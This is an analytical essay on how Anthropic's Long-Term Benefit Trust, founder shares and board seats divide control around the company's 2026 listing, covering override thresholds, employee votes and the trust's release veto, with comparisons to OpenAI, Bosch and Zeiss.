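Anthropic has given the trust one true veto elsewhere. The company's Responsible Scaling Policy, its own rules for managing catastrophic risks from its models, requires Risk Reports that assess those risks. The chief executive and the Responsible Scaling Officer normally have the final say on whether an assessment, and the resulting plan to develop or release a model, is adequate. Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic’s IPO filing raises a costly question*, describes an exception in which both the board and the trust must explicitly approve the report. It applies when the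 case for going ahead relies heavily on the argument that Anthropic's systems add relatively little to the risks that other developers' systems will create anyway.

It makes sense to give the veto to trustees with no money in the company. Any developer can say that its rivals will build the same thing, and the people who want to launch a product are badly placed to judge whether this is true or just convenient.

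The veto is narrow, though, and depends on management. Somebody has to decide that a report relies "heavily" on the argument, and managers who would rather avoid the trustees have a reason to build their case on something else. Sharma also asks who makes sure that the approvals come before the launch, and what happens if the board and the trust disagree. Because the veto comes from a company policy, Anthropic can change it without the shareholder vote it would need to change the rights of the Class T share.

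Before an ordinary release, a group of Anthropic employees called the Frontier Red Team analyses whether the model could help people carry out cyberattacks. The company then decides case by case whether to delay the model, restrict access to it or withhold it from general use. It offered Mythos Preview, a model with unusual hacking ability, only to selected users. The filing also says that Anthropic has chosen not to develop image and video generators, to keep its computing power for research and safety. The filing presents these as the company's own decisions.

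The trust is more closely connected to this process than its voting rights suggest. A safety and risk committee of the board helps oversee the process. According to KSL's *Who controls powerful AI?*, a reprint of another Reuters story, the committee's members in October were Narasimhan and Liddell. The trust fills both of their seats, so the trustees chose the two directors best placed to notice a dangerous release.

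But it is unclear how far the managers have to follow the board on such a question. Kevin Frazier, who directs a programme on AI and law at the University of Texas, said he had seen no explicit mandate for the managers to defer to the board (Stokel-Walker, 2026, *As Anthropic Goes Public*). The board could enforce its view by dismissing the chief executive, but that would be a drastic response to a disagreement over a launch date.

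The Class T share does not include a power to block the release of a model. OpenAI, Anthropic's main rival, has put such a power in writing. Its non-profit foundation can appoint and remove every director of the commercial company, and the foundation's safety committee can halt a release even if the model meets the company's own safety thresholds. OpenAI agreed to this in a memorandum with California's attorney general when it restructured in October 2025.

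OpenAI's foundation is not necessarily the stronger check. It owns 26% of the business, so its charitable work benefits when the company does well. Many of its directors also sit on the company's board, and Ellen Aprill, a tax law professor, told Stokel-Walker it would be hard for them not to be "dazzled by the potential for profits". Anthropic's trustees have no such stake, but in a dispute over one release they would have to rely on others to act.

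### A "controlled company"

Nasdaq, where Anthropic's shares trade, normally requires most of a company's directors to be independent, meaning that they do not work for the company or have close ties to it. Independent directors must also choose board candidates and set the top executives' pay. Nasdaq relaxes these rules for a "controlled company", in which one person, group or company holds more than half the voting power for the election of directors. The reasoning is that a dominant shareholder can protect its own interests. A controlled company must still have an independent audit committee.

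KSL reports that Anthropic's controlling shareholder is the trust, because the trust's share elects a majority of the board. The founders' 50.1% gives them only three of the seven seats. Controlling shareholders are usually founders, families or parent companies.

Anthropic has used the exemption to put Daniela Amodei on the board's nominating and governance committee. She does not count as independent because she is the company's president. The trustees must notify this committee before appointing a new trustee, Zinner reports. The committee can refuse the trust's choice for one of its four seats and send the matter to an employee vote, according to *Anthropic上市在即* (2026), 凤凰网's Chinese summary of a TechCrunch article.

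Nasdaq relaxes its rules because the trust is so powerful, and Anthropic uses the relaxed rules to put its president, a co-founder, on the committee that can challenge the trust. The company may have good reasons, since a president knows better than most outsiders what a board needs. But an investor who reads "controlled by an independent trust" might expect more independent directors, and on this committee the trust's control has led to fewer.

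### The same decisions at Bosch

Bosch's voting partnership has both kinds of power that Anthropic has divided between the trust and the founders.

| Decision | Bosch | Anthropic |
|---|---|---|
| Who sits on the board | Partnership elects 10 of 20, employees 10 | Trust elects 4 of 7, general vote 3 |
| Shareholder resolutions | Partnership, with 93% | Founder LLC, with 50.1% |
| Dividend | Partnership, at the shareholders' meeting | Board |
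| Binding orders to managers | Partnership, through a shareholder resolution | Board |
| Changes to the founding rules | Partnership | Board and general vote |

Anthropic's trust cannot rewrite any of Anthropic's rules by itself. At Bosch, the partnership could rewrite most of the company's rules without asking the founder's family, the charity or the employees, because changing a GmbH's articles takes three-quarters of the votes cast and the partnership has more than that.

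Delaware law leaves dividends to the board, so at Anthropic four directors chosen by the trust could refuse to pay one even if every shareholder wanted it. Through the directors it chooses, the trust can therefore strongly influence dividends without having a vote on them, just as it might delay a product.

Bosch's partnership is closer to the Founder LLC than to the trust in what it votes on. The partnership and the LLC each have a majority on general resolutions, and the shares they vote carry almost no claim on profits. Both include people who run the company, though at Bosch they were two of the ten partners, while the Founder LLC consists entirely of Anthropic's founders. The trust's members, like the partnership's, have no financial stake.

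This division of voting rights affects how disputes are settled. If Bosch's outside partners disagree with the chief executive about selling a business unit, they can settle it within the partnership and then cast a single block of votes. Anthropic's trustees and founders vote on different things, so neither side can outvote the other. Their disputes have to go through the board, where the trust's four directors have a majority of one.

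For a trust meant to prevent harm, the power to block decisions may matter more than the power to initiate them. Its directors can turn down a merger, refuse to issue new shares or hold back a model. They have much less power to improve the rules. To give Anthropic a safety committee like OpenAI's, with the committee's power to halt a release written into the charter, the trustees would need the support of a majority of the board and then, in most circumstances, of four of the seven co-founders.

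## How the trust's power was phased in

When Anthropic created the Class T stock in May 2023, it let the trust choose one of five directors, and shareholders chose the other four. The trust would gain a second seat and then a third, and Anthropic promised it a majority within four years.

In 2021, Anthropic wrote a forerunner of the trust, the Long-Term Benefit Committee, into the documents for an early funding round. The committee was not due to elect a director until 2023. Anthropic used the time to have lawyers look for weaknesses in the structure and to search for suitable trustees.

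### Six billion dollars or May 2027

Morley and colleagues explain that each increase in the trust's power depended on either the passage of time or the amount of money Anthropic had raised. A comment under *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation*, a 2024 post from the blog AI Lab Watch, quotes the terms for the third seat, which would give the trust its majority. The trust would gain that seat on 24 May 2027, or eight months after the board determined that Anthropic had raised $6 billion in total, whichever came first.

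The funding threshold gave the trust its right to the third seat in November 2024, two and a half years before the fixed date would have. In May 2023 Anthropic had raised about $1.2 billion in total, a fifth of the threshold. Amazon and Google then began to invest on a much larger scale. Given the November start, the board must have determined that the threshold was met around March 2024, when Amazon invested $2.75 billion. Anthropic had reached it in about ten months.

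The second seat came in July 2024. TIME's *How Anthropic Designed Itself to Avoid OpenAI’s Mistakes*, which drew on a copy of the incorporation documents, reported that May that Anthropic had already passed the fundraising milestones for both seats.

The wording let the board decide when the eight-month period tied to the $6 billion threshold began. When the board started that period in March 2024, the trust had not yet elected any directors, so the directors who made the decision belonged to the side that would lose its majority. If they had wanted to delay, the 2027 date would have limited how long they could. The eight months also gave the trustees time to look for candidates.

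Gaining a third seat also triggered a change that took effect a year later. Since November 2025, shareholders have needed larger majorities to alter the trust.

### Why Anthropic did not hand over the board at once

Anthropic gave two reasons for the gradual approach. The structure was an experiment, and the company wanted a chance to correct mistakes before the trustees had full power. It also suspected that a young company works best with simple governance and few people to consult. As the company grows, its effects on outsiders grow too, and checks on its managers become more important.

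The second reason also explains why Anthropic used the amount of money it raised as a trigger. Nobody could know in 2023 how powerful its models would be in a given year. But an AI developer spends much of what it raises on computing power, so the total raised is a rough measure of how large its models can get. A date alone would have left the trust with a minority of the seats through 2025 and 2026, when Anthropic grew fastest.

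Gradual change was probably also easier for investors to accept, though Anthropic did not present it as a concession to them. Investors in the 2023 round were buying into a company whose board would eventually answer mainly to people with no money in it, but they could expect to see how the trustees worked before that happened. Anthropic also created a new board seat for them and later investors to fill.

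In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman, who returned five days later after pressure from staff and investors. Anthropic's investors and customers asked Brian Israel, then its general counsel, whether the same could happen at Anthropic, and he told them it could not. According to TIME, he reasoned that even directors elected by the trust owe duties to the shareholders. The board had no trust-elected directors at the time.

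By November 2024, when the trust gained the right to appoint a majority of the board, the trustees had appointed only one director. Anthropic had therefore learned something from the trial period about how the trustees choose a director, but nothing about how a board with several of their directors would behave.

### The seats and the people in them

| Month | Seats the trust could fill | Seats it had filled | What changed |
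|---|---|---|---|
| September 2023 | 1 of 5 | 0 | Planned date of the first appointment |
| May 2024 | 1 of 5 | 1 | Jay Kreps joins |
| July 2024 | 2 of 5 | 1 | Trust gains second seat |
| November 2024 | 3 of 5 | 1 | Trust gains third seat |
| May 2025 | 3 of 5 | 2 | Reed Hastings joins |
| February 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 | Board grows to seven, Chris Liddell joins |
| April 2026 | 4 of 7 | 4 | Vas Narasimhan joins |
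| May 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 | Kreps resigns |
| October 2026 | 4 of 7 | 3 | Kreps's seat still empty |

Kreps, a co-founder and the chief executive of the data company Confluent, joined the board eight months after the planned date. Anthropic announced that Luke Muehlhauser of the charitable funder Open Philanthropy was stepping down at the same time, so the board stayed the same size. The fifth seat stayed empty for another year, until Hastings took it.

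Bloomberg's *Anthropic Names Former Microsoft, GM Executive Liddell to Board* (2026) dates Liddell's appointment to 13 February, but Anthropic did not state who had appointed him. loops infers by elimination that it was the trust. The announcement of Narasimhan's appointment two months later supports this. In it, Anthropic listed seven directors and described those appointed by the trust as a majority, which takes at least four. The trust appointed Kreps, Hastings and Narasimhan, and shareholders elect Dario and Daniela Amodei and Yasmin Razavi, of the investment firm Spark Capital, which leaves Liddell as the fourth trust appointee.

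According to Zinner, the trust has had the right to four of seven seats since February 2026, so the board grew in the same month that Liddell joined it. The trust's majority is still one seat, as it was with three of five, but the change may have solved an awkward problem for the founders.

Under the 2024 charter, once the trust had its three seats, holders of voting common stock would elect one director and holders of preferred stock, mostly outside investors, would elect another. In the second half of 2025, the five directors were Kreps, Hastings, Razavi and the two Amodeis. If those rules still applied, one of the Amodeis held a seat that the trust could have given to someone else. On the larger board, common shareholders elected two directors. The Amodeis held those two seats, so the trust could fill all of its own without removing either of them.

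The trust's use of its power can be measured in seat-months, with one counted for each month in which it could have had a director in a given seat. There were about 95 from September 2023 to October 2026, and directors known to be the trust's choices filled about 55 of them, or 58%. The figure rises to 70, or 74%, if the trustees were content to leave an Amodei in their third seat from November 2024 to February 2026.

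The trust's directors made up a majority of those serving on the board for less than six weeks, from 14 April 2026 until Kreps resigned on 22 May. In its registration statement that October, Anthropic described the Class T directors as a majority of the board's "authorized" members, a count that includes vacant seats.

### What one empty seat does

While one of the trust's four seats is empty, the trust keeps the right to fill it, and the founders cannot appoint their own candidate. But the board then has six directors, three from each side, so its votes can tie.

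Under Delaware's default rule, a motion needs votes from a majority of the directors present, so a tie defeats it. The pre-listing charter instead gave the chief executive the deciding vote, unless he had a conflict of interest. Two hypothetical motions illustrate the difference. In one, the trust's directors propose to delay a new model. In the other, the chief executive proposes to buy another company and the trust's directors object.

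| Motion | Trust has four directors | One seat empty, ties fail | One seat empty, chief executive breaks ties |
|---|---|---|---|
| Delay the model | Passes 4–3 | Fails 3–3 | Fails |
| Buy the company | Fails 3–4 | Fails 3–3 | Passes |

When one of the trust's four seats on the seven-member board is empty, its directors can't impose a decision on managers who could otherwise act without board approval. If ties fail, the trust's directors can still block anything that needs that approval. If the chief executive breaks ties, they lose that power too and have no more control than a minority until the seat is filled. It is unclear whether this rule survived the new charter of November 2026.

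The exception for conflicts may have mattered in the autumn of 2026, when Anthropic was preparing to issue the founders' Class F share and the trust had only three of the six directors. Dario Amodei stood to gain from the new share, so he would probably have had a conflict of interest and been unable to break a tie over the plan. The trust's three directors could then have blocked the plan by voting together, though they may have agreed with it.

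Since the listing, the fourth seat has also become harder to fill because employees may get to vote on the trust's candidate. The trust can therefore fill only three of seven seats on its own, compared with three of five under the 2024 charter. A long dispute over one candidate would have the same effect as Kreps's resignation.

### Whether the trustees were too slow

Outside observers complained early. The post *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* asked why the first appointment had taken until May 2024. Another, *Maybe Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust is powerless*, objected that Anthropic had not publicly shown that the trust could do anything shareholders disliked. In October 2026, loops was still urging the trustees to fill the vacant seat.

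The delay can reasonably be defended, because having the right to fill a seat doesn't oblige the trustees to fill it by a certain date. Good candidates are busy, and some need months to sell shares in a competitor or leave another post. A poor director can do more harm than a vacant seat. The trustees may also have had names ready for an emergency and preferred to wait for somebody better while nothing was urgent.

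This defence is convincing for the first eight months, when the trust was new and two of its five original trustees were leaving. It is less convincing for the 17 months between November 2024, when the trust could first fill a majority of the seats, and April 2026, when it did. The trustees may have been satisfied with the existing board, but neither outsiders nor a chief executive who wanted to know how closely the trustees were watching could tell whether they were satisfied or passive.

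Neil Buddy Shah, who chairs the trust, has said more about why it chose its directors than about when it chose them. He praised Kreps as someone who could guide the company as it grew. According to Anthropic, when Hastings joined, Shah cited his leadership experience, his philanthropy and his commitment to dealing with AI's effects on society.

The delay may have weakened the trust's position even if the board never split along these lines. When Anthropic enlarged the board in February 2026, only two of the five existing directors were known to be the trust's choices. With a third, the trustees could have bargained harder over the new rules, for example by asking for five seats out of seven.

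Critics have also questioned whether the directors know enough about AI risk. Kreps and Hastings built technology companies, Liddell was finance chief of Microsoft and General Motors, and Narasimhan runs a drug company. None of them made his career in AI safety. The criticism is fair, since the trust exists largely because of catastrophic risks, but it applies less to Narasimhan. He has overseen the development and approval of more than 35 medicines, and drug companies regularly decide whether a product that might hurt people has been tested enough to sell.

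### Twenty-two years at Bosch

Robert Bosch died in 1942, and his executors transferred the votes in 1964. Anthropic's trust gained the right to choose a majority of the board 18 months after the company created the trust's shares, and directors it had chosen made up a majority after 35 months.

The Bosch founder's will had not settled on one structure, so the outcome stayed open for 22 years. An employee in 1950 could not have known that a separate body of trustees would one day cast almost all the votes. Once the executors had decided, though, they gave the forerunner of today's voting partnership its power in a single step. The family's retreat from ownership in 2020 changed who held the capital much more than who held the votes.

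Anthropic did the reverse. It announced in 2023 that the trust would be able to choose most of the board by 2027 at the latest, but left open whom the trustees would choose and how quickly. An investor who read the charter that year could have predicted the trust's majority but not the founders' 50.1%, which came with the listing and limits what the trust's directors can change.

Bosch died in the middle of a war, so any fixed timetable he wrote in 1942 would soon have been out of date. His executors could wait for calmer conditions, but for two decades nobody knew who would finally control the company. Anthropic's $6 billion trigger had fewer drawbacks as a way to deal with an uncertain future, because the handover sped up automatically when the company grew faster than expected.

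The two companies also differ in who could revise the plan along the way. Robert Bosch died in 1942, leaving his executors to carry out his plan, whereas Anthropic's founders still run their company. The founders can correct a mistake in the design much sooner than Bosch's executors could, but they can also bargain for more power whenever the charter changes, as it did at least three times in 2026.

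## Who can override, change or end the arrangement

Anthropic's founders can bargain with the trustees whenever the company rewrites its charter. Under the 2023 terms, a large enough majority of shareholders can change the trust even if every trustee objects.

An override is any procedure that lets others change, suspend or end a vote-holder's power without its consent. Anthropic called its version a "failsafe" in *The Long-Term Benefit Trust*, its announcement of the arrangement, and acknowledged that its aims conflicted. It wanted the trust to withstand attempts to get around it when the stakes were high, but it also wanted a way to repair the trust, because people rarely get something so new right on the first try.

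### The 2023 terms and their thresholds

Morley and colleagues describe three ways to materially change the trust or its rights. The trustees and the shareholders can agree on a change. The trustees and the directors could also agree on one, but only until the trust gained the right to elect most of the board in November 2024. Had this route stayed open, the trustees could have picked directors who would approve whatever they proposed, and the shareholders would have had no say. A supermajority of shareholders can also make a change without the trustees.

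Anthropic expected most adjustments to happen by agreement. It made the override harder to use over time because it expected to gain experience and have less need to correct the design, while the stakes would be higher.

Neither Anthropic nor its lawyers said in 2023 how large the supermajority had to be. In June 2024 Zach Stein-Perlman, who wrote the blog AI Lab Watch, obtained the company's charter from the state of Delaware. *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* quotes the charter's "Transfer Approval Threshold", which shareholders could reach either group by group or with all votes counted together.

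| Votes needed under the 2024 charter | Until November 2025 | From November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Group by group: founders' voting common stock | more than 50% | 75% |
| Group by group: Series A preferred stock | more than 50% | 50% |
| Group by group: other voting preferred stock | more than 50% | 75% |
| Single count: all general votes | 75% | 85% |

The group-by-group method required approval from all three groups, so any one of them could block a change. The buyers of Series A, the stock Anthropic sold in its first large funding round in 2021, included Jaan Tallinn, a co-founder of Skype who has long funded work on the dangers of AI. Some of the people who could block a change were therefore unlikely to want a weaker trust.

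Later investors could outvote the founders and the early investors only through the single count. If the founders held 20% of the general votes, all the other shareholders together would have 80%, which was enough to meet the threshold in October 2025 but not a month later.

The charter also required at least 75% of the board to approve a change to the Class T stock provisions. On a board of five, that means four directors, so once the trust had elected three of the five, at least two of its three would have had to agree to a change. On a board of seven, it would take six directors, including at least three of the trust's four.

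This protection depended on the trustees appointing directors to the board seats they controlled. From November 2024 to May 2025, the board had four members, and the trust had chosen only one of them. If the rule counted only serving directors, the other three made up exactly 75% and could have approved a change over the objection of the trust's only director, provided the shareholders also agreed.

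### Charter, share and trust agreement

Somebody who wanted to remove the trust could try to amend the charter, convert the Class T share or amend the trust agreement. Each route has its own rules, so these percentages alone don't show what removing the trust would take.

An amendment to the charter could change the Class T share's powers, for example by cutting the trust's board seats from four to two. Converting the share into an ordinary one would end its special powers. An amendment to the trust agreement would change the rules for the trustees, such as how they choose new trustees or whom they may elect to the board, without changing the share itself.

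Anthropic apparently can't take away the trust's power as long as the trust declines to convert its share. According to loops, who read the September 2026 charter, conversion requires the trust's consent as well as supermajorities of several classes of stock. Stein-Perlman had read the 2024 version the same way, though the result seemed crazy to him.

Under Delaware law, a class of stock has the right to vote separately on any charter amendment that would adversely change its powers, even if the charter gives it no such vote. The trust is the only holder of Class T, so it could block an amendment that took away its board seats. The charter's 75% and 85% thresholds therefore seem to apply in addition to the trust's consent. They would protect the trust, and also protect other shareholders from a deal between the trustees and the managers.

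After finding no provision in the charter that lets shareholders overrule the trust, loops inferred that the override is in the trust's own documents. Morley and colleagues had written that the charter, the trust agreement and the main contracts between the trust and the company all use one set of amendment procedures, so the same percentages probably applied to the trust agreement.

If 85% of the votes supported a new clause in the trust agreement requiring the trustees to elect whomever the existing board nominates, the trustees would lose all their influence. The charter would be unchanged, and the Class T share would still elect four directors.

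A merger might be another way to get around the trust. Delaware law lets a company merge into one with a different charter, and a class of stock votes separately on the merger only if the charter gives it that right. The founders' majority could carry the shareholder vote, but the board has to approve a merger first. On a full board, at least one of the trust's four directors would have to vote with the other three. It is unclear whether Anthropic's charter closes this gap, though the lawyers who spent two years looking for weaknesses would have known about it. The 2024 charter required Anthropic to give the trust five days' notice before a transfer of stock that carried half of the voting power.

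### The argument that the trust was powerless

Before he had the charter, Stein-Perlman argued on AI Lab Watch that the trust might be unable to do anything shareholders disliked. Anthropic had said that a supermajority of shareholders could change the trust, but not how large that supermajority had to be. Amazon and Google might together own enough of the company to reach it easily. Even without a vote, trustees might avoid offending shareholders who could take away their power.

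Finally, he reasoned that because a company can easily publish a percentage, Anthropic had probably kept quiet because the percentage would look bad. He accepted that somebody might need to step in if the trust collapsed or did something illegitimate, but he objected to outsiders having no way to check.

The charter left non-voting preferred stock out of the count for an override, so an investor could own a large part of Anthropic without getting any closer to one. After trying to work out who held which shares, Stein-Perlman wrote in the discussion accompanying a copy of *Anthropic's Certificate of Incorporation* that he now tentatively thought the threshold was "super reasonable". The percentages Anthropic had kept private turned out not to be embarrassing, which counts against his inference that the secrecy was a sign of weakness.

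He had also worried about a clause that lets the company and some long-standing shareholders enforce the trust agreement, because it sounded like it would let them give the trustees orders. Someone he consulted told him such clauses are normal in Delaware and matter only if the trust breaks its own rules. He had not confirmed this and remained somewhat suspicious.

Another commenter, who had experience of boards, was more pessimistic. They replied to the original post that few governance structures are very effective, and that outsiders should assume a new one is mediocre until they see good evidence. Someone else pointed out that a structure can fail because of its design or because of how people use it. The first commenter was referring to how people use it.

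Stein-Perlman's argument was about the trust's design, which has held up fairly well. The evidence about its use was worse, because by then two trustees had left without being replaced and a board seat was empty. Kingston, a business ethics professor, returned to the debate in 2026 and asked whether the trust really elected a majority of the board. He answered only "kinda".

The part of the original argument that remains concerns the trust agreement. Strong charter protections are worth little if shareholders can easily rewrite the trustees' instructions. Morley and colleagues describe "harmonized" procedures that suggest shareholders cannot do this easily, but they are lawyers describing their own work.

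### Whether Anthropic has published the trust agreement

The agreement was still secret shortly before the listing. In early October 2026, loops urged Anthropic to publish it and a "Voting Agreement" that the trust seems to have signed and that might limit whom it can elect. Later that month, Bilanz called the trust opaque and reported that its provisions were still undisclosed.

Anthropic's filing came with 33 exhibits, including financing terms with suppliers, according to *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes* (Rijo, 2026). Anthropic also filed its charter, but it is unclear whether the trust agreement is among the exhibits. American securities rules require a company to file any voting trust agreement, but Anthropic's trust is not legally a voting trust. The company might still have to file the agreement if it counts as a material contract.

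The prospectus describes the main terms, and Anthropic is legally liable for material errors in it, so outsiders know far more than they did in 2024. But it only summarizes those terms, and a summary is less useful in a dispute, when the outcome can depend on a definition. For example, whether anyone can ever use the override could depend on whether "85%" means 85% of all shares or only of the shares voted.

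### Which coalition could remove the trust now

The listing eliminated the classes of preferred stock that the group-by-group method relied on. According to 凤凰网's summary of the new terms, the trust lasts until 85% of the ordinary shareholders vote to end it, or until it decides to withdraw and the board approves.

Who could reach 85% depends on whether the founders' Class F stock counts. Suppose first that only Class A shares count. The co-founders own about 15% of them, which leaves everybody else with about 85%, almost exactly the threshold. These figures are rough, so the founders may or may not be able to block the removal of the trust with their Class A shares. Any outside holder who voted no or forgot to vote would help them block it.

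If the Class F share does count, the founders' support is essential because the share carries 50.1% of the vote. They would still need another 34.9 percentage points from the 49.9% that belongs to Class A, or about 70% of those shares. Their own Class A holdings would supply 15 of those 70 percentage points, so they would have to persuade investors who own most of the remaining Class A stock. That is possible if the trust has done something that costs everyone money.

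| | Before the listing, from November 2025 | Since the listing |
|---|---|---|
| Founders alone | No | No |
| Founders with most investors | Yes, with 75% of founders' stock, half of Series A and 75% of other voting preferred | Yes, if the total reaches 85% |
| Investors without the founders | Yes, with 85% of general votes | Only if Class F does not count, and then barely |
| Amazon and Google with non-voting stock | No | No |

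The table assumes that, before the listing, the trust agreement used the same percentages as the charter. It covers the trust as a whole, because the new terms treat one of the trust's board seats differently.

Low turnout makes an override even harder. The 2024 charter based its percentages on all outstanding voting stock, and if the new terms do the same, an unvoted share has the same effect as a vote for the trust. Small investors in American companies typically vote less than a third of their shares. If they owned 20% of Class A and voted a third of it, the unvoted 13% alone would be nearly enough to defeat the proposal.

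The founders' 15% of Class A may shrink. Lichtenberg reports that each co-founder has pledged to give away 80% of their Anthropic stock, which would leave the founders with about 3%. Donating shares does not always transfer the votes, however. Rijo reports that Dario Amodei votes the shares of two charities.

In practice, ordinary shareholders will be able to remove the trust only in an emergency that almost all of them recognize, such as trustees taking bribes or no longer meeting. They could not do it over a delayed product. That weakens Stein-Perlman's point about trustees behaving well out of fear, because they have little reason to fear a removal that needs 85% of the votes.

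It also leaves investors with little protection if the trustees merely have poor judgement. *AI Corporate Governance and Ben & Jerry's Risk*, by the Harvard law professor Jesse Fried and the doctoral student Idan Reiter, examines guardians of a company's mission who can overrule its investors. Fortune (2026), reporting on the paper, counts only three companies that have ever had such guardians. They are Ben & Jerry's, the ice cream maker, where the arrangement failed; OpenAI, which has had one crisis; and Anthropic.

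Both cases ended badly, which is a warning, but two is a tiny sample and the count depends on the definition. Bosch's voting partnership and Mahle's MABEG have also been able to overrule the owners of nearly all the capital for about six decades. They don't fit Fortune's count because those owners are charities, which did not buy their shares for profit and have less reason to resist being overruled.

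### The seat that employees can decide

The override needs a huge majority, but a much smaller group can challenge the trust's decisions about one of its four directors. That director holds a "designated" seat, for which the trust needs extra approval. If the trustees choose someone for the seat, the board's nominating committee can refuse and send the choice to a vote of Anthropic's employees. The same applies if the trustees want to remove that director without cause, meaning without an accusation of misconduct.

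Business Standard's *Anthropic seeks 50.1% voting control for co-founders ahead of IPO* (2026) described the employees' shares, then still planned, as tie-breaker votes on some corporate issues. The description fits the procedure well, because employees cannot start anything themselves and vote only when the trust and the committee disagree.

Suppose the trustees want to fill the designated seat with a safety researcher who has publicly criticized Anthropic, and the committee refuses because it thinks she would be disruptive. The employees then decide whether she joins the board. If they side with the committee, the trustees have to find somebody else. At least under the terms 凤凰网 describes, the committee can't install its own candidate, so the seat could stay empty while the trustees and the committee argue.

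Removal is more dangerous for the trust. The trustees might want to remove the director in the designated seat because she has come to side with the managers in every dispute. If the committee refused and the employees voted to keep her, she would have the deciding vote between three directors whom the trust can replace at will and three whom the founders' majority elects. She would not need the support of either the trust or the founders as long as the employees liked her.

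Waiting for her term to run out might not help. By default, a Delaware director stays in office until someone succeeds her, and the committee could send each proposed successor to the employees too. Unless the charter has a rule against this, a popular director could remain for years.

There is a reasonable case for giving employees this role, since they understand the technology, many of them joined because of the company's mission, and they might stop trustees captured by an outside interest. But their pay includes stock and their managers decide their careers, so they are hardly neutral in a dispute between the trust and the managers. When OpenAI's board dismissed Sam Altman in 2023, more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave, and the board gave way. 凤凰网, following TechCrunch, comments that Anthropic seems to have turned this employee power into a formal rule.

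A formal rule is probably better than a mass threat to resign. The rule applies to one seat, and employees who lose the vote have still had a say. On the other hand, Anthropic's employees only have to vote, which is easier than organizing themselves and risking their jobs, as OpenAI's employees had to do.

### Whether founders and employees can overrule the trust

Founders and employees together can't end the trust, convert its share or affect the other three seats. The blogger Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, concluded that the founders will largely run Anthropic indefinitely and that "with the employees they can overrule" the trust, but this is too broad as a general description of the trust's powers.

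He is nearly right about the designated seat, but the founders still need the nominating committee, because employees vote only after it refuses the trust's choice. Daniela Amodei sits on the committee but may not have a majority there. If directors elected by the trust hold most of its seats, they could approve the trust's choice. The committee and the employees can therefore overrule the trustees together, and the founders are part of that coalition only if they can win a majority on the committee.

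One seat is enough to matter, though, because the trust's majority on the board is only one seat.

| The designated seat | Trust's side | Founders' side | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Director agrees with the trust | 4 | 3 | Trust's side wins |
| Seat is empty | 3 | 3 | Depends on the rule for ties |
| Director agrees with the founders, employees protect her | 3 | 4 | Founders' side wins |

The table assumes that everyone else votes with the people who elected them. Directors often won't, because they owe duties to the company, and Reed Hastings seems unlikely to take instructions from trustees. Still, the description "the trust elects a majority" leaves out a condition that Mowshowitz's reading captures. The majority is safe only if the trust has either a cooperative committee or the goodwill of Anthropic's staff.

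The situation in the last row would also make a merger possible again. Four directors could approve one, and the founders could win the shareholder vote. If the charter gives the Class T share no separate vote on mergers, the trust could lose all its powers because it could not replace one director. A court might well block a merger whose only purpose was to remove the trust, but the trustees would be much safer if the charter already prevented it.

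### When the founders' share lapses

Founder control ends if the founders' holding company has had fewer than three co-founders in it for 90 days, because the Class F share then lapses. The founders can also choose to give up control ten years after the listing, in November 2036 at the earliest.

The ordinary shareholders would then elect the three directors whom the founders elect now, but they couldn't elect all three at once. KSL reports that once the share is gone, the board will divide into three groups of similar size, whose members serve three-year terms. With seven directors, the groups would have two, two and three members, and one group would come up for election each year. Companies once widely used such staggered boards to slow hostile takeovers, but large American companies have mostly returned to electing all directors annually.

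At an ordinary company, a hostile buyer facing a staggered board has to win two annual elections to get a majority. At Anthropic, winning those elections would not give the buyer a majority, because the trust would still choose four of the seven directors. The staggering mainly delays change in the other three seats, though it might matter more if the trust later ended.

A staggered board could also affect the trust itself, because under Delaware's default rule shareholders can remove a director from such a board only for cause. If the charter applied that rule to Class T directors, trustees who regretted an appointment might have to wait up to three years to correct it, and they would lose much of their influence over the directors they elect. According to the registration statement, the trust can generally remove these directors, so Anthropic has probably made an exception for them.

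Mowshowitz expects the trust to run Anthropic once enough founders have gone. That is plausible, because the trust would be the only body left with a special share, and the 85% needed to end it would have to come from scattered public investors. He also thinks the trust looks more like a body for good corporate governance than one for AI safety, a criticism that would become more serious with no founders left to supply the expertise.

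The trust may not be permanent either. It can withdraw with the board's approval, and since it elects most of the board, four directors who agreed with the trustees could approve the withdrawal. According to KSL, the filing says such provisions are meant to "preserve long-term flexibility if circumstances change". Even if the Class T share passed to someone with no commitment to Anthropic's mission, the directors would still have to follow the charter's provisions on the public benefit. That duty is a weak substitute for trustees who care about the provisions, because only shareholders can enforce them.

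If both special shares are gone, the holders of Class A will finally control Anthropic like the shareholders of an ordinary company.

### At Bosch, only the partnership can change the rules

Bosch has no equivalent of the 85% vote. The voting partnership holds 93% of the votes, well above the three-quarters needed to amend the articles, unless the articles require more. The founder's descendants hold only 7%, and blocking an amendment would take more than 25%.

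The arrangement can end only if the partnership's members agree to end it. If they became lazy or began to favour their friends when filling management jobs, the foundation's directors and the whole Bosch family could agree that the arrangement had failed and propose at a shareholders' meeting that the foundation get its votes back. If the partners opposed the proposal, it would lose by 93% of the votes to 7%.

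The courts provide a limited check on the partners. German law lets shareholders, including those without votes, challenge a resolution that breaks the law or the company's articles. The foundation could therefore sue if the partners voted to hand Bosch's assets to themselves, but not merely because they ran the company unimaginatively. The state bodies that supervise German foundations have no power over the Bosch Foundation because it is legally a limited company. The tax office can withdraw its charitable status, but that would penalize the foundation without giving it any votes.

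Anthropic's shareholders have a stronger position on paper than Bosch's owners, although they may never be able to use it. This is probably because Anthropic had to persuade investors to put in billions of dollars, and they wanted some way out if the experiment went wrong. The Bosch Foundation acquired its shares in the settlement that took away its votes, so it had no bargaining power over the terms.

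The partnership's freedom also lets the people in charge adjust the rules at one meeting after an event such as the family giving up its capital in 2020 or a new law making an article unworkable. No outsider can hold up a sensible change to get a favour.

### Zeiss and the danger of rules nobody can change

Ernst Abbe, a physicist who had become a partner in Carl Zeiss's workshop, trusted written rules more than future vote-holders. He set up the Carl Zeiss Foundation in 1889 and in 1896 gave it a statute of more than a hundred sections. The statute set out the purpose of the business and the rights of its workers, and capped top salaries at ten times an average worker's income.

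Abbe wanted the statute to bind people after his death, so he made it very hard to amend. Broadly, his successors could change a provision only if new legal, technical or economic conditions had made it impossible or pointless to follow, not just because a different rule would work better.

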